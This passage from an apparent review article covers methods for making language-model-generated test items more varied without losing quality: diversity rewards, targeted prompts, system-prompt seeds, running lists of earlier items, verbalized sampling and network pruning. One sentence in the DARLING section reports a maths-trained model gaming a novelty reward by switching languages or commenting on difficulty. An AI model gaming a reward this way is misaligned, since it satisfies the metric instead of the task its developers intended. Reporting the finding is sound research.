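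In a second task, the models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, the answers contained 74.6% more distinct words than after standard preference optimization, but their reward was 6.4% lower. Compared with the original model's answers, they contained 13.6% more distinct words and had a 39.6% higher reward. Whether the added variety came with lower quality therefore depends on the comparison model. Raising ρ further increased variety and lowered quality, so the method improved the trade-off but did not remove it.

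The same experiments include the closest thing to a test of whether selecting the best answers reduces variety. The researchers had the original model write 100 answers for each title, then fine-tuned a copy on only the highest-scoring answer for each. The original model then wrote full stories around the words from each version. Stories based on the copy's words used fewer different words (704 instead of 766) and had a slightly higher quality score (0.1633 instead of 0.1609). The researchers did not train a copy on randomly chosen answers, so fine-tuning on the model's own output may have caused the narrowing regardless of quality. Counting different words also doesn't show whether the plots became less varied.

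Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, build variety into the reward itself. Their method, DARLING, has the model write eight answers to a prompt. A classifier trained on human judgements decides which answers mean the same, and each answer i gets a variety score D_i, the share of the other answers that differ from it. The reward is then

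r_i × Norm(D_i)

where r_i is the quality score and Norm rescales the variety scores to between 0 and 1. Suppose two of four scenarios are about theft, and leave out the rescaling. Each theft scenario differs from two of the other three, so a quality score of 0.9 becomes 0.6. A scenario with a unique plot and a quality score of 0.7 keeps its 0.7 and now ranks higher. A unique scenario with a quality score of zero still gets nothing.

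The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 chatbot requests. The win rate below is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, corrected for length. The last column is the average number of distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

| Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.9% | 5.28 |
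| Quality reward only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Quality reward only, without rescaling by spread | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Quality × variety (DARLING) | 55.2% | 5.49 |

The third row is needed for a fair comparison because DARLING does more than add a variety reward. The standard algorithm divides the differences in reward between answers by their standard deviation, which magnifies small and possibly meaningless differences. DARLING omits this step, and omitting it without any variety reward accounts for 3.8 of the 6.4 points by which DARLING beats standard training. On creative-writing prompts, DARLING and the quality-only model trained without this step were practically tied, with win rates of 68.8% and 68.1%. The experiment is strong evidence that rewarding variety can prevent the usual loss of variety without lowering quality, but weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that variety improves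 quality.

The reward has to be based on meaning. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual runs of four words instead, quality was similar but the number of distinct answers reached only 3.59. They also trained a different model on maths problems with the same four-word reward, and it often earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how difficult the problem was.

DARLING's variety score may be somewhat inflated, because its classifier was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets, with no explanation. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama model names Amazon all four times. The trained version names three different shops but, as a side effect, adds a long justification each time.

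Before DARLING training, the 70-billion-parameter model had a higher win rate than the 8-billion-parameter one (44.6%) but gave fewer distinct answers (2.95). After the small model was trained with DARLING, it beat the large model without DARLING on both measures, so the trade-off between quality and variety reflects ordinary training and isn't a fixed limit.

In *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) aim to spread a model's output as evenly as possible while keeping quality at a required level. In the simplest form of this problem, two equally good scenarios should be equally likely, whereas ordinary reward training would preserve any preference the model already had between them. Pan and colleagues report that variety increased with no loss of quality, and that in many cases quality improved too.

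### Specific requests for variety

Developers who can't retrain a model can still ask it for varied responses. In *LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent* (2025), Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues argue that such requests should state what kind of difference matters. For example, two solutions to a maths problem should use different strategies but reach the same answer, while two stories should differ in more than their characters' names.

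The researchers divided tasks into eight categories and tested seven of them with 300 prompts, collecting five answers to each. The task-specific prompt asked for differences in elements such as tone, genre, theme and structure for creative writing, and for different viewpoints for advice. Three language models judged whether answers differed in the relevant way, and two of the researchers agreed with these judgements on about 78% of 225 sampled pairs. The models also wrote a checklist for each prompt and used it to grade quality from 1 to 5.

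| Task and model | Distinct answers out of 5: plain prompt | Task-specific prompt | Quality: plain prompt | Task-specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing, GPT-4o | 1.52 | 3.92 | 4.61 | 4.30 |
| Creative writing, Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.50 | 3.82 | 4.54 | 4.57 |
| Creative writing, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.80 | 3.55 | 4.45 | 4.48 |
| Advice or opinions, GPT-4o | 1.14 | 4.12 | 4.76 | 4.05 |
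| Advice or opinions, Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.12 | 4.17 | 4.70 | 4.14 |
| Advice or opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 3.83 | 4.44 | 4.16 |

In creative writing, two of the three models gave 2 to 2.5 times as many distinct answers with no loss of quality. In advice, quality fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points for all three. Jain and colleagues call the trade-off negligible. That is fair compared with a general request for different answers, but the loss is harder to dismiss compared with a plain prompt. The general request had already lowered GPT-4o's score for advice to 4.17, with 3.52 distinct answers.

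Some of the loss may come from the length limit, because the task-specific prompt requested all five answers at once and they had to share 1,024 tokens. When GPT-4o wrote its creative answers one after another, with the earlier ones in view, it produced 3.20 distinct answers at a quality of 4.53, close to the plain prompt's 4.61.

This variety may also be less useful for tests. The prompt and the judges used the same list of creative elements, so a theft told once as a comedy and once as a tragedy could count as two distinct stories, even though a test taker could reuse the same solution for both. A developer of creativity items would have to ask for different conflicts and possible solutions, and have the judges check for those.

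Asking for variety may introduce errors into exam questions. In the category with a single correct answer, a general request for different responses led GPT-4o to give an average of 2.21 different answers out of five, although only one could be right. The task-specific prompt kept the average at 1.04.

Other attempts to increase variety have lowered quality more. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026), the method that produced the most varied analogies reduced average quality from 4.28 to 3.80, and no method was best on both variety and quality.

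### How the judge of quality affects the answer

Whether a trade-off appears can depend on the judge. Jain and colleagues also scored their answers with a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. With the task-specific prompt, the reward score for GPT-4o's creative answers fell from 0.89 to 0.10, and the score for its advice fell from 1.13 to −0.74. They argue that a reward model applies one standard to every task, while a checklist adapts to each prompt. But a checklist of three to five yes-or-no questions is coarse, since an answer can satisfy every question and still be dull, and most plain answers already scored near the maximum.

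When a judge is biased towards one style, only items in that style score well, so the items rated as good look alike. If it favours workplace dilemmas, the 20 highest-scoring scenarios will be workplace dilemmas, even if human experts would have approved many others.

The opposite bias is equally possible. CPIG's scorer rates originality, and Shypula and colleagues' rubric for stories gives credit for avoiding clichés. On a creative-writing benchmark, DARLING did best on the criteria for originality and avoiding clichés. When a quality score partly rewards being unusual, high-scoring outputs will tend to differ from each other, so it is less surprising that quality and variety rise together. Scoring the same outputs with two judges that have different preferences would show how much of the relationship depends on the judge.

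Removing duplicates before the comparison can also hide a trade-off, as it may have done for CPIG. Generators A and B would then both look fully varied, with 15 distinct items out of 15 and 25 out of 25. The quality scores of the removed items would show whether a generator had repeated its best items.

### From repeated prompts to item pools

Almost all of these results come from sampling the same prompt many times, but item generators often change the prompt from item to item, as CPIG does with its word lists. Preference training reduced variety less across different prompts than among answers to the same prompt, according to earlier research cited in *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026), which blends a post-trained model with its base model to adjust the balance. A developer with 50 different word lists may therefore lose less variety by choosing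 a better model than the persona and story experiments suggest. This would help much only if the word lists changed the plot as well as the names.

Applying effective semantic diversity to test items also requires a definition of validity that suits them. Code can be checked by running it, but a scenario is valid only if it helps to separate more creative people from less creative ones, which can't be known until people have answered it. Expert approval, which Luchini and colleagues used for their design problems, is a practical substitute. Developers could then compare generators by counting the distinct items among those approved and dividing by the number reviewed.

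## Ways to keep a generated pool varied

A developer can reduce repetition before, during and after generation. *The Ultimate Tutorial for AI-driven Scale Development in Generative Psychometrics* (Russell-Lasalandra, Golino and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-GENIE, a free software package for developing questionnaires that does all three. A language model writes items about several named aspects of a trait and is given its earlier items as it works. The program then computes embeddings of the items and applies Unique Variable Analysis (UVA), which links items in a network and removes those that share nearly all their neighbours. Finally, it removes items that don't fit reliably into any group, and a human reviews the rest.

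Most tests of AI-GENIE involve the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics* (2026) also describes the approach's use on items about musical development.

### Varied seeds

The easiest way to vary the pool is to put something different in each prompt, as CPIG does with its word lists. But this may vary only the details specified in the prompt. *Diverse, not Short* (2025), which builds a dataset of short stories, started with 1,000 prompts that each contained a different set of three words. The researchers had not run out of word sets, since their list of 300 words allows about 4.5 million, but the stories still repeated themselves. They therefore added a second call in which the model redrafted each story under extra constraints, which doubled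 the number of calls.

The seed can also be a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model write ten system prompts and picked one at random for each answer. Their full method, SEPO, searches for ten prompts that make the model behave differently. It tests candidate prompts on a few tasks and rejects those that lead to poor answers. It then compares each remaining candidate with the prompt that produces the most similar answers, among those already chosen and the default. The candidate whose answers differ most from its closest match is added to the set, and the process repeats.

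The table shows average scores from a language-model judge, on scales from 1 to 5, for three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of creative tasks.

| Method | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 3.72 | 1.92 |
| Min-p sampling | 3.75 | 1.78 |
| Ten system prompts, not optimized | 3.50 | 2.95 |
| Ten system prompts from SEPO | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Earlier answers in view | 3.00 | 2.81 |
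| Several answers with probabilities (verbalized sampling) | 2.35 | 2.38 |

The ten unoptimized prompts raised diversity by one point and lowered quality by 0.22. SEPO raised diversity by another half point and lowered quality by another 0.20. Its average quality score stayed above 3, the score for a competent answer that does what the task asks, though a test developer would want more than that from an item.

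Prompts that look different can produce similar answers. When Chen and colleagues chose the ten of 640 candidate prompts whose wording differed most, the smallest model scored 2.51 for diversity on one dataset. With SEPO, which compares the answers, the same model scored 3.63, although quality was 0.33 lower. A developer could choose seeds of any kind the same way, by generating a few items from each and keeping the seeds whose items differ.

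Adding more seeds brings diminishing returns. Let w be the average distance between two answers from the same prompt and b the average distance between answers from different prompts. With K equally likely prompts, the average distance between two answers is

D = w/K + (1 − 1/K) b

On a set of maths problems, this distance rose from 0.071 with one prompt to 0.101 with ten, so b is about 0.104. By the formula, two prompts would raise the distance to 0.088, which is more than half of the gain from using ten, and five would raise it to 0.098, almost 90% of that gain. After that, extra prompts help only if they differ more from the others.

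Searching for good prompts takes hundreds of calls, but developers may be able to reuse the prompts with other models. Ten prompts that SEPO found with the 1.7-billion-parameter model raised the diversity of a 32-billion-parameter model by 1.28 points and lowered its quality by 0.11.

### Showing the generator its earlier items

In *Prompt Engineering for Scale Development in Generative Psychometrics*, Russell-Lasalandra and Golino (2026) compared six prompt designs within AI-GENIE. They used four OpenAI models at three temperatures and generated 100 pools of at least 60 statements for each combination of settings and trait. They requested eight statements per call, two for each of four attributes. For extraversion, the attributes were friendly, positive, assertive and energetic.

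The basic prompt contained little more than this request. Other designs added detailed instructions, the role of an expert test developer, ten example items from an existing questionnaire, or both the role and the examples. The sixth design, adaptive prompting, included all of these, plus a running list of every statement the model had written for the trait and an instruction not to repeat, rephrase or reuse the content of anything on the list.

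The table shows how many items UVA removed from a pool of about 60, averaged over the three temperatures.

| Model | Basic prompt | Adaptive prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35.9 | 2.3 | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 2.7 | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.6 | 5.1 | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.1 | 8.0 | 53% |

GPT-5.1, the newest model, was the most repetitive with the basic prompt. At the lowest temperature, UVA removed 41 of its 60 items. GPT-5.1 also improved the most when the prompt included its earlier items. With that prompt, 56 to 57 items remained after the whole pipeline, compared with 16 to 29 with the basic prompt.

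The improvement came from the running list. The four designs without it changed redundancy only slightly, and sometimes increased it, even though one of them differed from the adaptive design only in lacking the list. Developers can use a running list with any commercial model, and it requires no training.

The simulation measures quality only indirectly, and no human judged whether the items were clear or measured the trait. AI-GENIE groups the items in its network into clusters and uses normalized mutual information (NMI) to compare the clusters with the attributes the items should measure, where 100% is a perfect match. After pruning, GPT-5.1 averaged 98% with the adaptive prompt and 92% with the basic one.

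GPT-4o at a temperature of 1.5 was an exception, with a lower final NMI under the adaptive prompt (85.8%) than under the basic one (94.3%). UVA still removed fewer items under the adaptive prompt, but slightly fewer survived the whole pipeline, so the step that removes unstable items must have removed more. The high temperature and the growing list of forbidden content may together have led GPT-4o to write items that fit the attributes less well, but the simulation did not test this.

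Russell-Lasalandra and Golino call this the only condition in which adaptive prompting lowered the final score, but their results show two smaller declines. GPT-4o fell from 93.5% to 92.4% at a temperature of 1.0, and GPT-OSS-20B fell from 92.4% to 92.2% at 1.5. The second decline is too small to matter, but GPT-4o seems to have had a mild version of the problem at an ordinary temperature too.

Because UVA works from embeddings here, some of the reduction may reflect new wording and settings more than new content. For example, people might answer a statement about talking to strangers at a party the same way as one about talking to strangers on a train. When the critics of the hivemind study reworded their prompts, the embeddings spread out without a clear increase in the number of ideas. People's answers to the generated items would show whether the same happened here.

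Including the full list of earlier items in each call also takes a lot of compute when the pool is large. If each call generates eight items, the model reads 4c(c − 1) earlier items in total over c calls. That is 224 for a pool of 64 items but 62,000 for a pool of 1,000.

Lingo and Chhajer avoid this by showing the model only a summary of the pool. Their prompt contains the ten most recent items, five from the most crowded regions of the embedding space, and the number of items in each category. It also rotates through four strategies, such as asking what a marine biologist would do differently. A cosine filter with a threshold of 0.85 then removes near-duplicates.

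With this system, none of the ideas in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of ideas in the first 50, compared with 5.6% under a plain prompt, but the filter guarantees this result because it applies the same threshold that defines a near-duplicate. The number of clusters is better evidence, since each run of the full system produced 17 or 18, while runs with the plain prompt produced 2 to 17. The system cost about $0.50 per 1,000 candidates.

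The program can also select for variety as the pool grows. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), the generator sees the existing items E, and the program keeps the valid candidates that would raise a diversity score the most. For a candidate c, the gain is

D(E ∪ {c}) − D(E)

A pool of two completely dissimilar items has a Vendi score of 2. Adding a third item unlike either of them would raise the score to 3, a gain of 1, while adding an exact copy of one would lower it to 1.89, a gain of −0.11. Unlike a fixed threshold, this rule ranks all the candidates, but it still needs the validity check because nonsensical items also raise the score.

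Earlier output can also reduce variety by anchoring the model to its first ideas. *PopGen* (2026), which generates varied strategies for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, found that continuing a conversation improved quality but reduced diversity, because later proposals kept to the themes of earlier ones. With a stronger model, the conversational method gained 1.00 point in quality and lost 0.06 in diversity. A method that generated candidates first and merged them in a separate step gained 0.57 in quality and 0.04 in diversity.

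Chen and colleagues found the opposite, with higher diversity and lower quality when the model could see its earlier answers. But their baseline was a set of separate answers, whereas *PopGen*'s was a method that already asked for several candidates at once. AI-GENIE's prompt also forbids any reuse of content, which a conversation history alone does not do.

### Asking for several candidates with probabilities

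Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling together with their account of typicality bias. A typical prompt asks the model for five responses and a probability for each. It can also ask only for unusual responses, with probabilities below 0.10.

The argument assumes a model so collapsed that it always gives its most likely response. If asked for a joke about coffee, it tells the same one every time. If asked for five jokes with probabilities, it gives its most likely list, which contains five different jokes. The method then picks one joke from this list, choosing each joke i with its stated probability p_i. If every p_i is within ε of the base model's probability for that joke, the method reproduces the base model's distribution to within ε.

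The proof assumes a list long enough to include every possible response. A list of five omits nearly all of them, so the proof shows only what the method could achieve in principle.

In tests on poems, stories and jokes, embedding-based diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with a direct request. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
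|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list accounts for almost all of the gain for jokes, but the probabilities seem to matter more for stories, which are closer to test scenarios.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), however, found no consistent benefit from the probabilities. It compared verbalized sampling with a request for a full list, using simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 50 answers, Llama 8B covered 89.8% of the correct answers with probabilities and 88.6% without them, while GPT-4o covered 84.3% with them and 89.8% without. Listing facts differs from inventing plots, but the plain list is the better one to try first because it is simpler.

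*Lost in the Request* (2026) combines a menu of framings with a selection rule to build a test for email agents. When the researchers asked the model for one rewrite of each request, it kept using the same stock opening. They now ask for six at once and assign each a different framing from the menu. After some automatic checks, a program gives priority to the candidate whose opening words are least common among the rewrites already kept. The menu and the selection rule probably account for much of the variety, and scenario developers could use the same approach with a menu of conflicts.

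Lingo and Chhajer use the probabilities as a filter. The model estimates how likely another model would be to propose the same idea, and the program discards any idea with an estimate of 0.10 or higher, such as a smart water bottle at 0.45. The estimates are not accurate probabilities, but Lingo and Chhajer consider them good enough to separate obvious ideas from less obvious ones.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment on maths questions is the closest to writing an exam. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition questions by each method, and another model added solutions. The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on each set and tested them on maths benchmarks. Average accuracy was 32.8% without this training. It fell to 30.6% after training on questions requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with plain lists, 36.1% with verbalized sampling and 37.5% when each new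 request for five questions also included the earlier ones. The varied sets were better training material, but that doesn't mean they were better exam questions.

How much verbalized sampling lowers quality depends heavily on the model. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard version lowered quality, but less in larger models, where more elaborate versions improved it. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, which used only small models, quality fell from 3.72 to 2.35 and diversity rose by less than half a point. Together, these results suggest that the method suits large models but not small ones.

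Language models judged quality in both studies, which may exaggerate the drop in quality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that such judges prefer text they find easy to predict, and verbalized sampling aims for less predictable text. This preference is unlikely to explain all of a 1.4-point drop. For test items, the greater danger is that a low-probability statement is unusual because it barely measures the trait.

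### A grid of required topics

To build a grid, the developer lists the topics a test should cover, crosses them with a second list, such as levels of difficulty, and has the generator write items for every cell. AI-GENIE does this on a small scale by requesting two statements per attribute. A grid prevents one common topic from dominating the pool, but it can't stop repetition within a cell, and it omits any topic missing from the lists.

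In *PopGen*'s comparison, a method that first divides the range of possible answers into categories did worse than the best alternatives. The researchers attribute this to the fact that meaningful categories for strategies are hard to find.

In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) tested whether a grid helps to catch faults in an AI agent that handles customer service for a simulated airline. A language model extracted 30 requirements from the airline's policy and wrote three scenarios for each: a routine case, an edge case, and a case where the customer behaves in an adversarial but harmless way. This gave 90 scenarios, with eight customer personas spread among them.

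Yadav then introduced seven faults, one at a time, such as deleting a policy clause, removing the tool that cancels reservations, or making the agent transfer every customer to a human. A fault counted as detected if the agent's pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the 95% interval excluded zero.

The 90 generated scenarios detected one fault out of seven, the constant transfers, and the 50 hand-written tasks detected none. Random sets of 50 generated scenarios didn't reliably detect any fault either, so the small advantage may have come from the larger number of scenarios. But in a second setting, a simulated shop, the hand-written tasks detected the constant transfers, with a drop of 17 points, and the generated ones missed them, with a drop of 10.

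In a further comparison of sets of 30 scenarios, a set of only routine cases detected none of the seven faults. Yadav then tested 20 mixed sets of the same size against all seven faults. These 140 trials produced six detections, five of them for the constant transfers. Variety in the kind of scenario may have helped, but mostly with one fault and in only a quarter of the mixed sets. The mixed sets also covered different requirements, which could explain part of the difference. The effect of the number of personas is unclear because sets with more personas were also larger.

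Yadav planted the faults, modelling them on failures that other researchers had documented in AI agents. The study therefore can't show that a more varied pool catches more naturally occurring failures, and the evidence is weak even for planted ones.

The study explains more convincingly why a varied test can miss a serious fault. A fault can directly lower the pass rate by at most b/N, where N is the number of scenarios and b is the number that involve the faulty part and that the agent would otherwise pass. Twelve of the 90 scenarios involved the missing cancellation tool, and the agent had passed eight of them before the tool was removed. The largest possible direct drop was therefore 8/90, or 8.9 points, which is below the threshold for detection. All eight failed once the tool was gone. The pass rate fell by 67 points among the 12 relevant scenarios but by only 8 points over the whole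 test.

A wide grid therefore works better with a separate score for each cell, and each cell needs several items for its score to be reliable. The grid must also contain the right cells. For the simulated shop, the generator extracted no requirement about transferring customers to a human, so no cell covered the most important fault.

### Pruning with a network

Pruning removes repetition that remains after generation. A cosine filter compares two items directly, whereas unique variable analysis (UVA) compares how they relate to all the other items. *Measuring the influence of beliefs in belief networks* (2021) describes using UVA on survey answers, where redundant questions have nearly the same links to the rest of the network. UVA doesn't require the researcher to specify which traits the questions measure.

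Each point in AI-GENIE's network is an item, and the strength of a link shows how closely two items are related after accounting for the others. The similarity that all items on extraversion share therefore counts for less than it does in a cosine filter. These calculations normally use people's answers, but AI-GENIE uses the items' embeddings, treating each of the 1,536 dimensions of its default embedding model as one respondent.

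UVA then computes the weighted topological overlap of each pair. For positive links, this is

ω_ij = (Σ_u a_iu a_uj + a_ij) / (min(k_i, k_j) + 1 − a_ij)

where a_ij is the strength of the link between items i and j, u runs over all the other items, and k_i is the sum of item i's links. Suppose two statements have a link of 0.5, and both also have links of 0.4 to the same two other statements. Then k is 1.3 for each, and

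ω = (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.5) / (1.3 + 1 − 0.5) = 0.46

Two statements with a link of 0.2, no neighbours in common and k = 1 would have an overlap of 0.2/1.8 = 0.11. The version in *An Experimental Study of Dimension Reduction Methods on Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) combines redundant variables until every overlap is below 0.25. In each redundant group, AI-GENIE instead keeps the item that overlaps least with the rest of the pool, deletes the others and recalculates.

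In the stability step that follows, the program generates 100 new versions of the data from a statistical model of the embeddings and clusters the items in each. It removes items that often switch clusters and repeats the step until the remaining items are stable.

In Russell-Lasalandra and Golino's simulation, pruning raised GPT-5.1's NMI by about 7.5 to 10 points without adaptive prompting and by 5 to 6 points with it. Some improvement is almost inevitable, because the program removes the items that are hardest to cluster and then measures how well the rest cluster. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues cite stronger evidence from nationally representative samples, where the best models' items formed the same groups in people's answers as in embeddings. But agreement about which trait an item belongs to doesn't show that the program deleted the right duplicates.

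### The same items under five embedding models

Brooks (2026), in *What Reaches Expert Review?*, tested how much the choice of embedding model affects which items survive AI-GENIE. Two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 3 27B, wrote 400 pools of 80 personality items (32,000 in total), with recent items in context as they wrote. Each pool covered one trait, with 20 items for each of its four attributes. Brooks ran every pool through AI-GENIE's steps with five embedding models.

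Brooks also compared two ways of building the network after UVA. TMFG keeps a fixed number of strong links, while the graphical lasso estimates all links together and sets the weak ones to zero. For each pair of embedding models, Brooks measured overlap as the number of items both kept divided by the number either kept. The average overlap was 0.41 to 0.57 with TMFG and 0.67 to 0.76 with the graphical lasso.

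These values are not far above chance. On average, TMFG kept about 57% of the items and the graphical lasso 78%. Two random selections would overlap by about 0.40 if each kept 57% of the items, and by about 0.64 if each kept 78%. The comparison is rough because the share kept varies between embedding models, but it suggests that the graphical lasso's higher overlap comes largely from deleting fewer items, and that the choice of embedding model strongly affects which items are kept.

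Redundancy filtering is probably not the main source of the disagreement. UVA removed only about 10% of the items, perhaps because the generators had been given their recent items. The stability step removed another 33% with TMFG and 12% with the graphical lasso. Some of the disagreement is harmless, because it doesn't matter much which of two near-duplicates survives.

Pruning can also remove whole attributes, which is more serious. With TMFG and the embedding model BGE-M3, it removed all 20 items for an attribute in 119 of 1,596 cases (7.5%). With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen embedding model, this happened in 27 of 1,600 cases (1.7%), and with the graphical lasso it was rare. The clustering score can improve even when an attribute is lost, because the remaining items may form neater groups. A developer who filled a grid before pruning should therefore recount the items in each cell afterwards.

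Brooks then used the surviving items to assemble 40-item questionnaires intended for expert review, with two items for each of the 20 attributes. Every questionnaire that Brooks could complete covered all the attributes, but those built with different embedding models shared a median of only 6 of 40 items. Low overlap is less surprising here, because each attribute had up to 400 candidates for two places, and many were probably about equally good. Since no experts or respondents evaluated the items, the study doesn't show which embedding model led to better ones.

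Deleting items automatically based on one embedding model is therefore risky. A developer could run the pruning with two or three models and have a person decide where they disagree. Requiring both network methods to approve an item would not be a safe alternative. In Brooks's data, this rule removed 35% of the items that at least one method had kept and did not consistently improve the other checks.

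### Whether prompting is enough

Jiang and colleagues, Karouzos and colleagues, and *PRISM* (2026) argue that the model itself needs to change, while Zhang and colleagues see more potential in prompting.

The verbalized sampling experiment supports both views. Verbalized sampling recovered about two thirds of a base model's variety, while a direct request to the same trained model kept only 24%. Prompting therefore made a large difference but did not restore all of the variety.

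The two sides also have different uses in mind. *PRISM* is partly about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns little if its attempts at a problem are nearly identical. A test developer only needs the finished pool to be varied, so they can show the model its earlier items, even if it would repeat itself without them.

The simulation suggests that prompting a strong model is enough to prevent most near-duplicates in a pool of about 60 personality statements, at least as measured by embeddings. Diversity-aware training, such as Lanchantin and colleagues' method, is easier to justify for small models, which lost more quality with verbalized sampling and benefited less from seeing earlier items. But only people who can retrain the model can use it.

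For long scenarios and pools of thousands of items, the question is still open. None of these studies uses the same item-writing task to compare a model trained for variety with an ordinary model given its earlier items. Such a comparison would need people to count distinct plots.
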